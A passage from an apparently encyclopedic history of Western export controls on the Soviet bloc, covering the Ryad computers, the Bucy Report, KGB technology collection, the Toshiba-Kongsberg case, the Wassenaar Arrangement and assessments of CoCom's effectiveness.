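| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 (East German) | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The ES-1040 was the most reliable of the three. East German engineers took IBM equipment apart, measured and analysed its components, and then needed at least 7,000 man-years to develop a production prototype. In 1977 the CIA believed they were attempting a complete duplicate, but its 1980 study found that some of the machine's internal logic was original and that the circuit board did not appear to be a copy of any Western board. East Germany also had better access to Western parts and know-how than its partners, so its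 success does not show that others could have done the same by taking a computer apart.

Copying from Western publications could also mislead the designers. Soviet engineers chose twelve-layer circuit boards for the ES-1050, a large model, probably influenced by enthusiastic Western articles. American designers typically used no more than four layers for a comparable number of components, and had become less enthusiastic about multilayer boards because too many came out faulty. Some customers' ES-1050s hardly worked for long periods after installation.

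### Output and the lag behind IBM

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969. The planners had wanted production to start in 1970, but the ES-1020 passed its tests only in 1971, and series production began in late 1972. IBM had begun producing the corresponding machines in 1964 and 1965. Holland noted that very little of the equipment on show was working when the partners presented their computers in Moscow in mid-1973.

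The CIA estimated that the partners built 1,701 Ryads between 1971 and 1975, or 10 to 15% of what they had expected. It inferred that expectation from a Soviet planning official's hint in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available. Its count also included Hungarian computers based on a licensed French design, which could not run IBM programs. Przhijalkovskiy counts 1,025 Soviet and Bulgarian machines up to 1975, whereas the CIA credited the Soviet Union alone with 1,370. His figure is probably better, since the CIA relied partly on émigrés and visitors to the factories and described its own estimate for 1975 as tenuous. Soviet and Bulgarian output then rose to 5,195 machines from 1976 to 1980, and by 1979 the ES series made up about 72% of Soviet computers.

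IBM's newer System/370, which came out in 1970, soon offered virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space almost as if it were main memory. The partners completed the first prototypes of their answer, Ryad II, in 1976, but the Soviet models that went to customers in late 1979 still lacked virtual memory. In 1975 and 1976, IBM talked to the Soviet radio ministry about cooperation, but it could not get the American government's approval, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

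In 1977 the CIA estimated that Soviet computer technology was roughly ten years behind the West. Its 1980 study estimated a lag of about seven years for general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and predicted that by the late 1980s Soviet users would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The wider weaknesses of the Soviet economy and the strategy of copying both contributed to the lag. Ryad's designers could not start on a new feature until IBM had revealed it, and their growing stock of IBM-compatible programs made it harder to switch to a different design. IBM was also starting to move parts of its operating systems into confidential microprograms, which were much harder to obtain and reuse. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to respond by trying to steal them.

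### The Bucy Report

By the mid-1970s American officials had begun to ask whether their export controls covered the right things. The Defense Department assigned the question to a task force led by Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments, whose chips Soviet factories were trying to copy. The resulting study, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report.

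It mainly argued that the government should control design and manufacturing know-how and worry much less about finished products. A country that learns how to make jet engines can go on to develop better ones, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back or control how the buyer uses it. The task force therefore saw little value in a buyer's promise to use know-how or manufacturing equipment only for civilian purposes.

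Four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips, ranked 17 ways of transferring technology to another country by their effectiveness. The most effective were supplying complete, ready-to-run factories, and joint ventures and licences that included extensive teaching. Product sales without detailed operating and maintenance information ranked near the bottom, with sales literature and trade exhibits. The subcommittees concluded that taking a product apart was "rarely an effective technique" for learning the current methods of making it.

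The task force wanted controls to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- large bodies of design and manufacturing information, especially with teaching;
- "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line;
- products that came with advanced instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them.

The task force would have released most other commercial products quickly, after checking what each product itself could do. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, of which 20 to 25 concerned communist countries, and officials appeared to give routine sales as much attention as transfers of know-how. The task force also distinguished small improvements, which other countries would soon reach anyway, from sudden advances. It recommended withholding every key element of a sudden advance from all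 countries outside CoCom, and cutting off further strategic know-how to any member that passed one on.

Executives of companies that sold high-technology products chaired all four of the task force's subcommittees, and their companies stood to gain from lighter controls on product sales. Still, the Ryad project mostly supports the task force's conclusions. Soviet engineers had the Texas Instruments circuit diagrams but could not make equally good chips. By contrast, a circuit-board factory in Minsk, built with a French company at a cost of $55 million, produced a million eight-layer boards a year. The East German ES-1040 is the main counterexample, but the engineers took so long that the IBM design was no longer current when they finished.

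Congress adopted much of the argument. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Secretary of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with emphasis on the task force's three categories. This became the Military Critical Technologies List. Bucy's group had wanted to control fewer things more strictly, but in July 1982 the Reagan administration was proposing to expand the list and strengthen export controls generally, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

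### Where software fitted

None of the task force's subcommittees dealt with computers or software. The distinction between products and know-how works badly for software, because a buyer can copy a program without knowing how to write one. Soviet programmers lacked the skill to develop IBM's operating systems further, but they could supply an adapted version with every new Ryad. The Bucy Report's advice to relax controls on ordinary product sales would therefore have given away more in software than in hardware.

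CoCom kept its lists secret, and it is uncertain when it first controlled software as a separate item. In 1979 its industrial list had ten headings, from metalworking machinery to rubber products, and none mentioned software. Programs may have fallen under the entries for computers. A separate entry would have been hard to enforce in some member countries. The Defense Science Board pointed out that their laws allowed governments to control only products, not technical data.

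## Theft, smuggling and the end of CoCom, 1979 to 1996

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter responded partly with export controls. Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that Carter cancelled several computer sales and stopped equipment bound for a truck plant on the Kama River. CoCom's members also largely stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union until 1989. Soviet organisations that had been buying Western computers with permission now had more reason to acquire them illegally.

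### Stricter controls and the personal computer

The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, wanted a longer embargo list and better enforcement. In January 1982 it persuaded its allies to send officials of undersecretary rank to a CoCom meeting, the first at that level since the 1950s. Lewis (1990) reports in *COCOM* that the talks led to a full review of the list and a call for more equal national controls, including on re-exports. But Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan argued for years that a much shorter list would be more credible and easier to enforce. Neither side could change the list alone. Lewis observes that governments tended to be lax in enforcing controls they thought unnecessary.

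The US Customs Service ran Operation Exodus, a campaign to catch illegal exports. Customs competed with the Commerce Department, which was seeking search powers and weapons for its own agents. Commerce officials privately dismissed Exodus as partly self-promotion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US agencies vie in curbing exports*.

The governments disagreed over personal computers for most of the decade. Many of the machines exceeded CoCom's performance limits, although anyone in the West could buy one in a shop. The Bucy Report of 1976 had favoured releasing most commercial products, but not computers. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the task force thought that even everyday use of computers would increase Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Opponents of the controls replied that nobody could keep track of small machines made by the million.

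In 1984 CoCom lifted its controls on the simplest computers and kept them on more powerful ones. Lewis reports that in 1988 a National Research Council panel judged the American computer controls unenforceable, mainly because companies in many countries now competed in the market. In July 1989, despite the Defense Department's objections, the Commerce Department lifted controls on a widely copied class of office computer, then about five years old, on the grounds that it was available abroad.

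### The pipeline dispute of 1982

A more serious quarrel concerned goods that CoCom did not embargo. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying pipe and compressor equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas and the orders. The Reagan administration objected that the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Western Europe dependent on Soviet energy.

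When the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European manufacturers could still deliver, although many of their turbines used General Electric designs or parts. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The ban applied even to contracts they had already signed.

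The French government ordered companies to honour their contracts, so a French company now faced American penalties if it shipped its compressors and French penalties if it did not. The British government forbade several companies to comply with the American order. In September a Dutch court ordered an American company's subsidiary to deliver its goods, ruling that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. The American government barred some of the companies that shipped from receiving American goods, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the pipeline went ahead.

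American exporters lost some of their customers' trust because of the dispute. The National Academies panel that reviewed the controls in 1991 found, using evidence gathered on visits to Europe, Asia and Canada, that applying foreign policy controls outside the United States had seriously damaged the country's reputation as a reliable supplier. Congress had already responded in 1985 by requiring the President to consult it and American business before imposing such controls. The law also protected existing contracts, unless the sale would breach the peace or contribute directly to the threat that had prompted the controls.

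### Directorate T and the Farewell documents

While the allies argued over lawful trade, Soviet intelligence officers were collecting much of what the lists were meant to withhold. In 1970 the Soviet leadership created Directorate T, the science and technology branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence service. By the mid-1980s it probably had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The officers abroad worked in units called Line X and usually posed as science attachés or trade officials. The military intelligence service, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all required to collect technology alongside their other work.

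The officers had requests to fill from weapons designers. A designer who wanted a Western product applied through one of twelve industrial ministries to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials). The CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology* describes how the VPK ranked requests by how badly a weapons project needed the item and how many other projects could use it. The VPK then set a spending limit and gave the order to one or more collecting agencies, including the KGB, the GRU and the Eastern European services. A state committee passed on what they obtained, and every year the ministries reported how useful it had been.

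In the mid-1970s the radio ministry used this system to request technical documents on IBM's System/370 computers for the Ryad project, and the VPK gave the order to the KGB. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips, and the VPK assigned the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade to get one. They succeeded, and Soviet engineers copied the machine's design. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, this saved them several hundred man-years of work.

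About half a billion roubles a year were available for such purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. But the system was less orderly than its procedures suggest. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry found evidence in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer, and that Soviet buyers often outbid one another.

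Much of the collecting was legal. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the Soviet Union acquired each year were unclassified, and many came from conferences and public databases. Visits were another source. Weiss describes a Soviet guest at Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. One Soviet delegation obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to see nearly every American computer and chip company, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

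American officials had only scattered clues to this system until 1981, when a KGB colonel named Vladimir Vetrov began working for French intelligence, which called him "Farewell". Vetrov, an engineer, evaluated the material that Directorate T collected, so he saw both its successes and its unmet requests. He gave the French photographs of about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and provided over 100 leads to people they had recruited. President Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov that July. Western governments later expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and by Weiss's account Line X collapsed in Europe. Soviet investigators arrested Vetrov for stabbing a fellow officer to death, then discovered his spying, and the Soviet Union executed him.

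Weiss writes that Line X had met two thirds to three quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's report gives a much lower rate for the whole VPK programme, with about a third of requirements wholly or partly met each year. The figures may be compatible, because Line X was only one of the collectors and a requirement missed one year could be met in a later one. The lower annual rate suggests that export controls and security measures obstructed collection, as the report argues.

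In January 1982 Weiss also suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American agencies use the list of unmet requests to sabotage Soviet industry, by letting Line X acquire altered products that would pass inspection and fail later. He writes that faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He calls the operation a great success but does not measure the damage, and his judgment should be treated with some caution because the idea was his own.

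The Bucy Report had advised protecting manufacturing knowledge and worrying less about products. In the collection records, however, most VPK requests for technology seem to have been for hardware, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that protecting dual-use products mattered just as much as protecting know-how. But many of those products were testing and production machines, which Bucy's task force had also wanted to control.

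### A diversion, step by step

The VPK mostly wanted single specimens to copy. Soviet factories also needed production equipment in quantity, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade ran a separate programme to get it, with many intelligence officers on its staff. In one year in the early 1970s, the programme illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for processing chips. By 1985, American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in such diversions.

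Independent traders handled many of the deals for a fee or commission. They signed contracts in Moscow or under cover of lawful business, received payment by letter of credit and arranged their own shipping. Soviet officials risked very little if customs officers seized the goods.

Richard Mueller, a West German, was one of the busiest of these traders and at one time controlled more than 75 firms. Time reported that a government put him on a list of forbidden technology customers in 1981. Between then and 1983 he nevertheless bought two VAX computers from the West German subsidiary of their American maker, Digital Equipment. He bought them through a firm called Deutsche Integrated Time, and both went missing. The VAX was powerful for its size, and Soviet engineers wanted it for designing chips.

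In 1983 Mueller tried to obtain seven more, in three steps:

1. **A front company placed the order.** Firms that Mueller controlled in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines in the United States, so his name did not have to appear.
2. **The front company posed as the end user.** On paper, the computers had a customer outside the Soviet bloc. Digital Equipment apparently delivered them to South Africa, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), a New Zealand newspaper report.
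3. **The goods moved on through a transit country.** The crates travelled to northern Europe by sea. An officer in a transit port sees cargo passing between two foreign countries, and has little reason to check whether the original seller's government approved the next leg.

The plan failed because American officials learned of the shipment. They warned West Germany a day before the container ship *Elgaren* was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop, according to Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. A judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but an appeals panel overruled the judge before the ship could leave. More equipment reached the Swedish port of Helsingborg, where officials stopped it an hour before it was due to leave for the Soviet Union, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The computers were general-purpose machines that could help with military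 work, so that report exaggerated when it called the cargo a complete missile guidance system.

Tech Monitor, citing the New York Times, reported that the Defense Department later traded the seized VAXes to the Air Force for an IBM computer, which it used to track export licences. A plaque dedicated the new computer centre to the KGB, "which funded this project".

South Africa and Sweden were both outside CoCom, so stopping such shipments depended on governments that had no part in its decisions. The United States offered some of them easier licensing if they controlled re-exports and let officials check deliveries. By 1988, Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Singapore had received some of these benefits. The National Academies panel found that other CoCom members gave non-member countries no comparable reward for cooperating, and that nobody seriously penalised those that refused.

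### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when Soviet buyers were looking for machines that could cut very precise ship propellers. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8% owned by the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. The large trading house C. Itoh acted as broker, and the deal needed no front company or transit country.

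King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the two sales. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. In April 1983 the company agreed to sell four smaller machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and software for the larger machines, sent specialists to Leningrad to install them and signed a five-year service agreement.

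The machines were valuable because the computer could control many axes, or independent directions of movement, at the same time. A propeller blade curves in several directions, so a machine with more axes can follow its shape more closely and leave a smoother surface. The MBP-110 had nine axes and the smaller machines had five. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more.

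Both companies therefore lied on their licence applications. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the large machines were a permitted two-axis model for a civilian electricity plant in Leningrad, and disguised the smaller ones as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controls were for the simpler model. Officials in both countries relied on the paperwork and approved the sales without discovering the deception.

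Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and eventually reported the sale to CoCom. In the other, the Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the cause. *Hard Then, Harder Now* follows the second, and dates the discovery to 1987. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst who worked on the investigation, supports a different order of events, starting in the first half of 1986 with intelligence that the Soviet Union had acquired a large number of important machine tools. The United States raised the matter with Japan twice that year, the second time in December. Japan rejected the charge both times, relying on information from Toshiba for its December reply. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan admitted the violation only after the story reached the American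 press that spring.

Toshiba Corporation then commissioned a law firm to investigate its subsidiary. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the lawyers found Toshiba Machine's most senior managers had knowingly authorised the sales. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the lawyers' report also described whistle-blowers being silenced and records being burned. Toshiba Corporation maintained that it had not known of the sales, and it had an obvious interest in showing that only its subsidiary was to blame.

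### Earlier sales and the penalties

Toshiba also argued that the Soviet Union already had comparable technology, claiming that French submarine equipment was in use there, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Norwegian police uncovered a much wider trade, in which French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many went to military plants, where they helped make nuclear arms and submarine propellers. This may explain why Soviet buyers insisted on Kongsberg controls for the Toshiba machines.

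The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of $100 million in lost sales, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Several executives resigned, including two at Toshiba Corporation. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

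In August 1988, US Congress passed a three-year ban on imports of goods made by Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Trading Company and any other foreign company that the President found had knowingly helped with the sales. Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk lost only their right to sell to the US government for the same period. Exceptions covered spare parts, essential components, contracts made before 30 June 1987 and some defence purchases. American shops could still sell Toshiba televisions and laptops. The White House's *Executive Order 12661* (1988) put these measures into force on 28 December. Later accounts often exaggerate the penalties. Galeev and Sastry, for example, write that the White House fully banned imports of Toshiba products, although the Reagan administration had opposed trade sanctions.

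Congress set harsher terms for future offenders. If a company's violation substantially strengthened Soviet forces in critical areas such as submarine warfare, the President had to ban the company's imports and bar it from government contracts for two to five years. The same penalties would apply to the parent company unless it had not known of the violation and its government had an effective export control system.

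The 1988 law named none of the French, British, Italian or West German companies that had sold similar machines, although the President could have added any that had helped with the Toshiba sale. Anger over the American trade deficit with Japan partly explained the focus on Toshiba, and new accusations prolonged the controversy. In August 1987 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found what *The Toshiba Case* calls strong but not conclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had supplied chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* listed the alleged sales of a complete chip factory to Czechoslovakia and a production line to East Germany. Japan investigated and denied any wrongdoing. When the CIA analyst presented the evidence to senior officials, one participant thought General Colin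 Powell left unconvinced.

### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

A ship's propeller makes noise when its blades vibrate or form bubbles in the water, and more accurately shaped blades reduce both. The Pentagon claimed that the Toshiba machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. Some accounts put the improvement at twentyfold and the cost to the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion, which is too wide a range to be very useful. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, though their location was later disputed.

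The timing counts against the larger claims. The first two machines were not ready for use until December 1983, and the Soviet navy had been putting quieter submarines into service since the late 1970s. Submarine noise also comes from engines, gears and pumps, not only propellers. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the KGB from the late 1960s, had revealed to the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. Researchers at the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed a sound analyser, obtained by the GRU, among the Western equipment that Soviet engineers used to make submarines quieter. The 140 European machines make it even harder to isolate the effect of Toshiba's eight.

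Officials also had reasons to stress the damage. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharply higher submarine spending. The machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make better propellers, and perhaps make them more quickly, but the public evidence does not show that the machines caused the general improvement in Soviet submarines.

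### The shorter list and the end of CoCom

The scandal led CoCom to strengthen enforcement just as its members were losing interest in the embargo. In January 1988 it set up a working group on common standards for licensing and enforcement, and the members promised to meet those standards by April 1991. By then the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. In early 1990 Robert Mosbacher, the American commerce secretary, called the continued controls on East Germany "absurd", since the country was about to unite with a CoCom member. That May the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, called for dismantling what he termed the CoCom wall through Europe.

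The United States gave up much of its resistance at a meeting in Paris on 6 and 7 June 1990. The members agreed to replace the industrial list with a shorter "core list", which they planned to finish in the spring of 1991. They also eased controls on Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. Lewis explains that the American position was to let Eastern European countries receive more advanced technology than the Soviet Union if they prevented its re-export to the Soviet Union. The members had made a similar distinction for China in 1985, when they allowed it to buy more advanced goods than other communist countries without a CoCom review.

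The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, which left CoCom without its main target. Western governments were now giving aid to Russia, and they worried more about arms reaching countries such as Iran and North Korea. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its members kept their national controls while they negotiated a replacement.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The replacement began work in 1996 and is named after Wassenaar, the Dutch town where its founders met. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use items and, like CoCom, is not based on a treaty. Russia and several former members of the Soviet bloc joined alongside the Western states. The table compares the two systems, using *Hard Then, Harder Now* as a source for Wassenaar.

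| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist countries | No named country |
| Participants | 17 by 1990, all American allies | 42 by 2025, including Russia and India |
| Who decides on a sale of a listed item | All members, for items that need an exception | The exporting country alone |
| Effect of another member's objection | Blocks the sale | None |
| Main obligation | Follow the agreed embargo | Exchange information about exports |

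Under Wassenaar, if Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a foreign buyer, France may approve an equivalent sale the next day. For some items, France must tell the other participants that it has approved the sale, but they cannot stop the delivery.

The participants still agree on common control lists, which many governments copy into national law. A decision at Wassenaar can therefore affect exporters in dozens of countries, as a limit on cryptography did in 1998. China has never joined, but Russia is a participant and can veto changes to the lists, because they require consensus, as they did in CoCom. Russia has used its veto to obstruct updates as its relations with the West have worsened.

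## What CoCom achieved

Whether CoCom worked depends on its goal. Its supporters variously hoped to stop the Soviet Union from matching Western military power, to preserve a Western lead in particular technologies, and to make catching up expensive. According to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991), the American controls mainly aimed to prevent or delay improvements in Soviet-bloc forces. By that standard, an embargo that only caused delay could count as a success, but nobody has convincingly shown how long the delay was.

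### Military parity

If the aim was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, CoCom failed. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno point out that Soviet forces posed a dangerous threat to NATO for four decades. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense rated Soviet materials, explosives and sensors for weapons such as tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles as roughly equal to Western ones or slightly better. Three years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, a Pentagon study found that Soviet tanks and artillery matched or surpassed Western ones. The study put the United States well ahead in microelectronics, fast data processing, aerodynamics and stealth aircraft.

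CoCom had controlled computers and integrated circuits since the 1960s, so if the embargo slowed the Soviet Union, we would expect the American lead in electronics. But American companies were strongest in those fields anyway and might have led without the embargo.

A lead in civilian technology also did not guarantee better weapons. A National Academies panel that reviewed intelligence on the subject explained why in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). Soviet planners gave arms projects priority for money, scientists and equipment, while Western weapons often contained older technology than commercial products did. Many Soviet weapons in service were therefore as modern as Western ones, even though Soviet civilian technology was years behind.

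### The lead in electronics and computers

Officials usually expressed the Western lead in years. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate in *Foreign Policy* by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work. Later estimates came from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the 1987 panel and the CIA's secret study *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* (1985).

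| Estimate by | Field | Western or American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in 1985 | 4–6 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Computers' internal memory | At least 3 years |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |
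| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years on average |

Only Mountain thought the controls had contributed to the lead, and he ran the programme he was judging. The two to five years are the size of the whole lead, not the part that the embargo added.

The Defense Department's figures imply that Soviet acquisitions had roughly halved the country's lag in microelectronics within a decade. Officials based this on more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired, some legally, but gave no calculation for the number of years. An undated CIA text gives a similar estimate, with the lag falling from ten years to about five, and then turns to the question of how to "stem this tide". Both agencies were arguing for stricter controls and probably used much of the same intelligence, so their agreement adds little support for the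 estimate.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile. A lead of 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s could hardly have shrunk to two to five by 1978 and then been four to six in 1985. Mountain and his successors probably measured different things. The estimated lead depends on whether an analyst compares the first working samples, the start of production or reliable mass production. Soviet factories often took years to move between these stages.

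The 1987 panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not closing the gap in most dual-use technology. Since the panel looked at many fields, its conclusion does not rule out faster Soviet progress in chips. But the panel warned that the Soviet officials who wrote the Farewell documents had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors.

Even the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the Soviet lag in microelectronics to grow again. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A processor as the KR580IK80A. But to copy newer chips, they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master more complex manufacturing steps, which would take longer and require better Western equipment.

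In a 1981 book on Soviet use of Western technology, the economist Philip Hanson, who had no export control programme to defend, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay progress. His conclusion is a judgement, but the evidence does not support anything much more precise.

### The price of catching up

There is stronger evidence that CoCom made Western technology more expensive for the Soviet Union. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the 1987 panel cited intelligence estimates that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they obtained illegally. The panel concluded that the controls slowed such purchases and raised their cost, but rarely stopped a determined and well-funded buyer.

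The Defense Department tried to quantify the benefit in a study it sponsored in 1985. Military and technical experts started with 2,000 applications to export directly to the Soviet bloc and picked out 79 that had been refused and that involved important, advanced technology with a high potential for copying. They estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. NATO countries would have had to spend a similar amount to counter the improved Soviet forces.

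The 1987 panel doubted these figures. The experts had not checked whether the Soviet Union had obtained the same technology elsewhere or could have used it, and they assumed that refusing a licence kept the technology out of Soviet hands. The panel asked the Defense Department for the underlying data but did not receive them. It did think the small number of cases suggested that most of the benefit came from controlling a narrow range of goods.

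In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that Soviet intelligence services had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. This figure is often used to show how badly the embargo leaked, but it included technology collected openly, and McMahon gave it while officials were urging American companies to guard their technology better. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later estimated that Soviet and Eastern European intelligence services had supplied 60 to 70% of everything acquired through the Soviet military-industrial programme, and about 90% of what Soviet officials considered most significant.

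These percentages measure only what the Soviet Union obtained, so they cannot show how much the controls kept from it. A high share for spies could mean that the embargo had blocked ordinary purchases, or that the most valuable material was classified and never for sale. Stolen documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, for example, saved Soviet designers about five years by their own estimate, but export licensing could not have prevented the theft. The 1987 panel therefore rejected the success of Soviet espionage as an argument for stricter controls on dual-use products.

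The panel also reported that about 70% of the Western items Soviet collectors sought and obtained were under some form of export control. The share was the same in 1976–1980 as in 1981–1985, although Western governments had tightened the controls in between. The stricter rules therefore did not obviously push collectors towards uncontrolled goods, but the constant share does not show whether they obtained more or fewer controlled ones.

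### Whether the Soviet Union would have lagged anyway

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. In their view, Soviet organisations obtained a great deal of Western technology but struggled to use it well, spread it to other factories or improve on it. The Ryad computers followed this pattern.

Hanson found another example in the chemical industry, where imports of Western plant led to continuing dependence on Western suppliers. In one case, British exporters had written "open valve A" in their operating instructions, and the Soviet managers made them change it to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

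Soviet managers had good reasons to be cautious about new processes, because their superiors judged them by whether they met production quotas and installing a new process could interrupt output. They also had no reward comparable to the large profits a Western firm might earn by taking the same risk. The 1987 panel added that secrecy cut research institutes off from one another and from the design bureaus that needed their results. It thought reliance on Western models, which were often out of date by the time engineers had copied them, might even have widened the Soviet lag.

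Any buyer would have faced some of the difficulty. American companies needed considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even when the staff had all the equipment and manufacturing details.

The embargo's effects are hard to separate from those of the Soviet economy, because the embargo could make technology harder to absorb. Factories learn to use a machine with help from the seller's engineers, manuals, training courses and spare parts, and a smuggled machine may come with none of these. If it stands idle, an observer could blame either Soviet management or the embargo. The controls also lasted for most of the Soviet Union's post-war history, so no later Soviet period without them exists for comparison. The looser controls of the 1970s are a poor test too, because Soviet intelligence was collecting more technology at the same time.

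The British company was evidently willing to explain its equipment, so lack of access cannot account for the trouble at the chemical plant. The plant is weaker evidence about the arms industry, which had the best scientists and first claim on supplies, and was better at using new technology. Soviet economic weakness therefore explains the backwardness of civilian industry better than it explains any delay in weapons.

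The Soviet government's own trade policy also makes CoCom's effect harder to judge. According to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023), Stalin's refusal to let the Soviet bloc join the Marshall Plan began a long period of limited trade with the West. This limited trade made the embargo easier to enforce, and it would have restricted Soviet access to Western technology even without CoCom.

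### What the controls cost exporters and allies

The best-known estimate of the economic cost is $9.3 billion for the United States in 1985, which the consultant William Finan calculated for the 1987 panel. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* starts with analytic instruments, a type of laboratory equipment. American officials had first loosened and then tightened their interpretation of the controls on these instruments, so Finan could compare exports under different rules. He found that the controls had reduced sales by 7 to 12%.

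Finan then applied a rate of 10% to all goods that American companies sold to other CoCom countries, except Canada, under individual licences. He used a somewhat higher rate for other Western countries, half the rate for distribution licences and a tenth of it for goods that needed no specific approval. These rates gave a total of $5.9 billion in lost sales to non-communist countries.

Finan noted that Western Europe and Japan had sold the Soviet bloc about $16 billion worth of manufactured goods in 1985, while American companies had sold it less than $1 billion worth. He assumed that American companies could have won a tenth of the trade that needed no individual licence, or another $1.4 billion. Paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits each added about $0.5 billion. He estimated that 188,000 jobs were lost and that national output was $17.1 billion lower,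 including knock-on effects.

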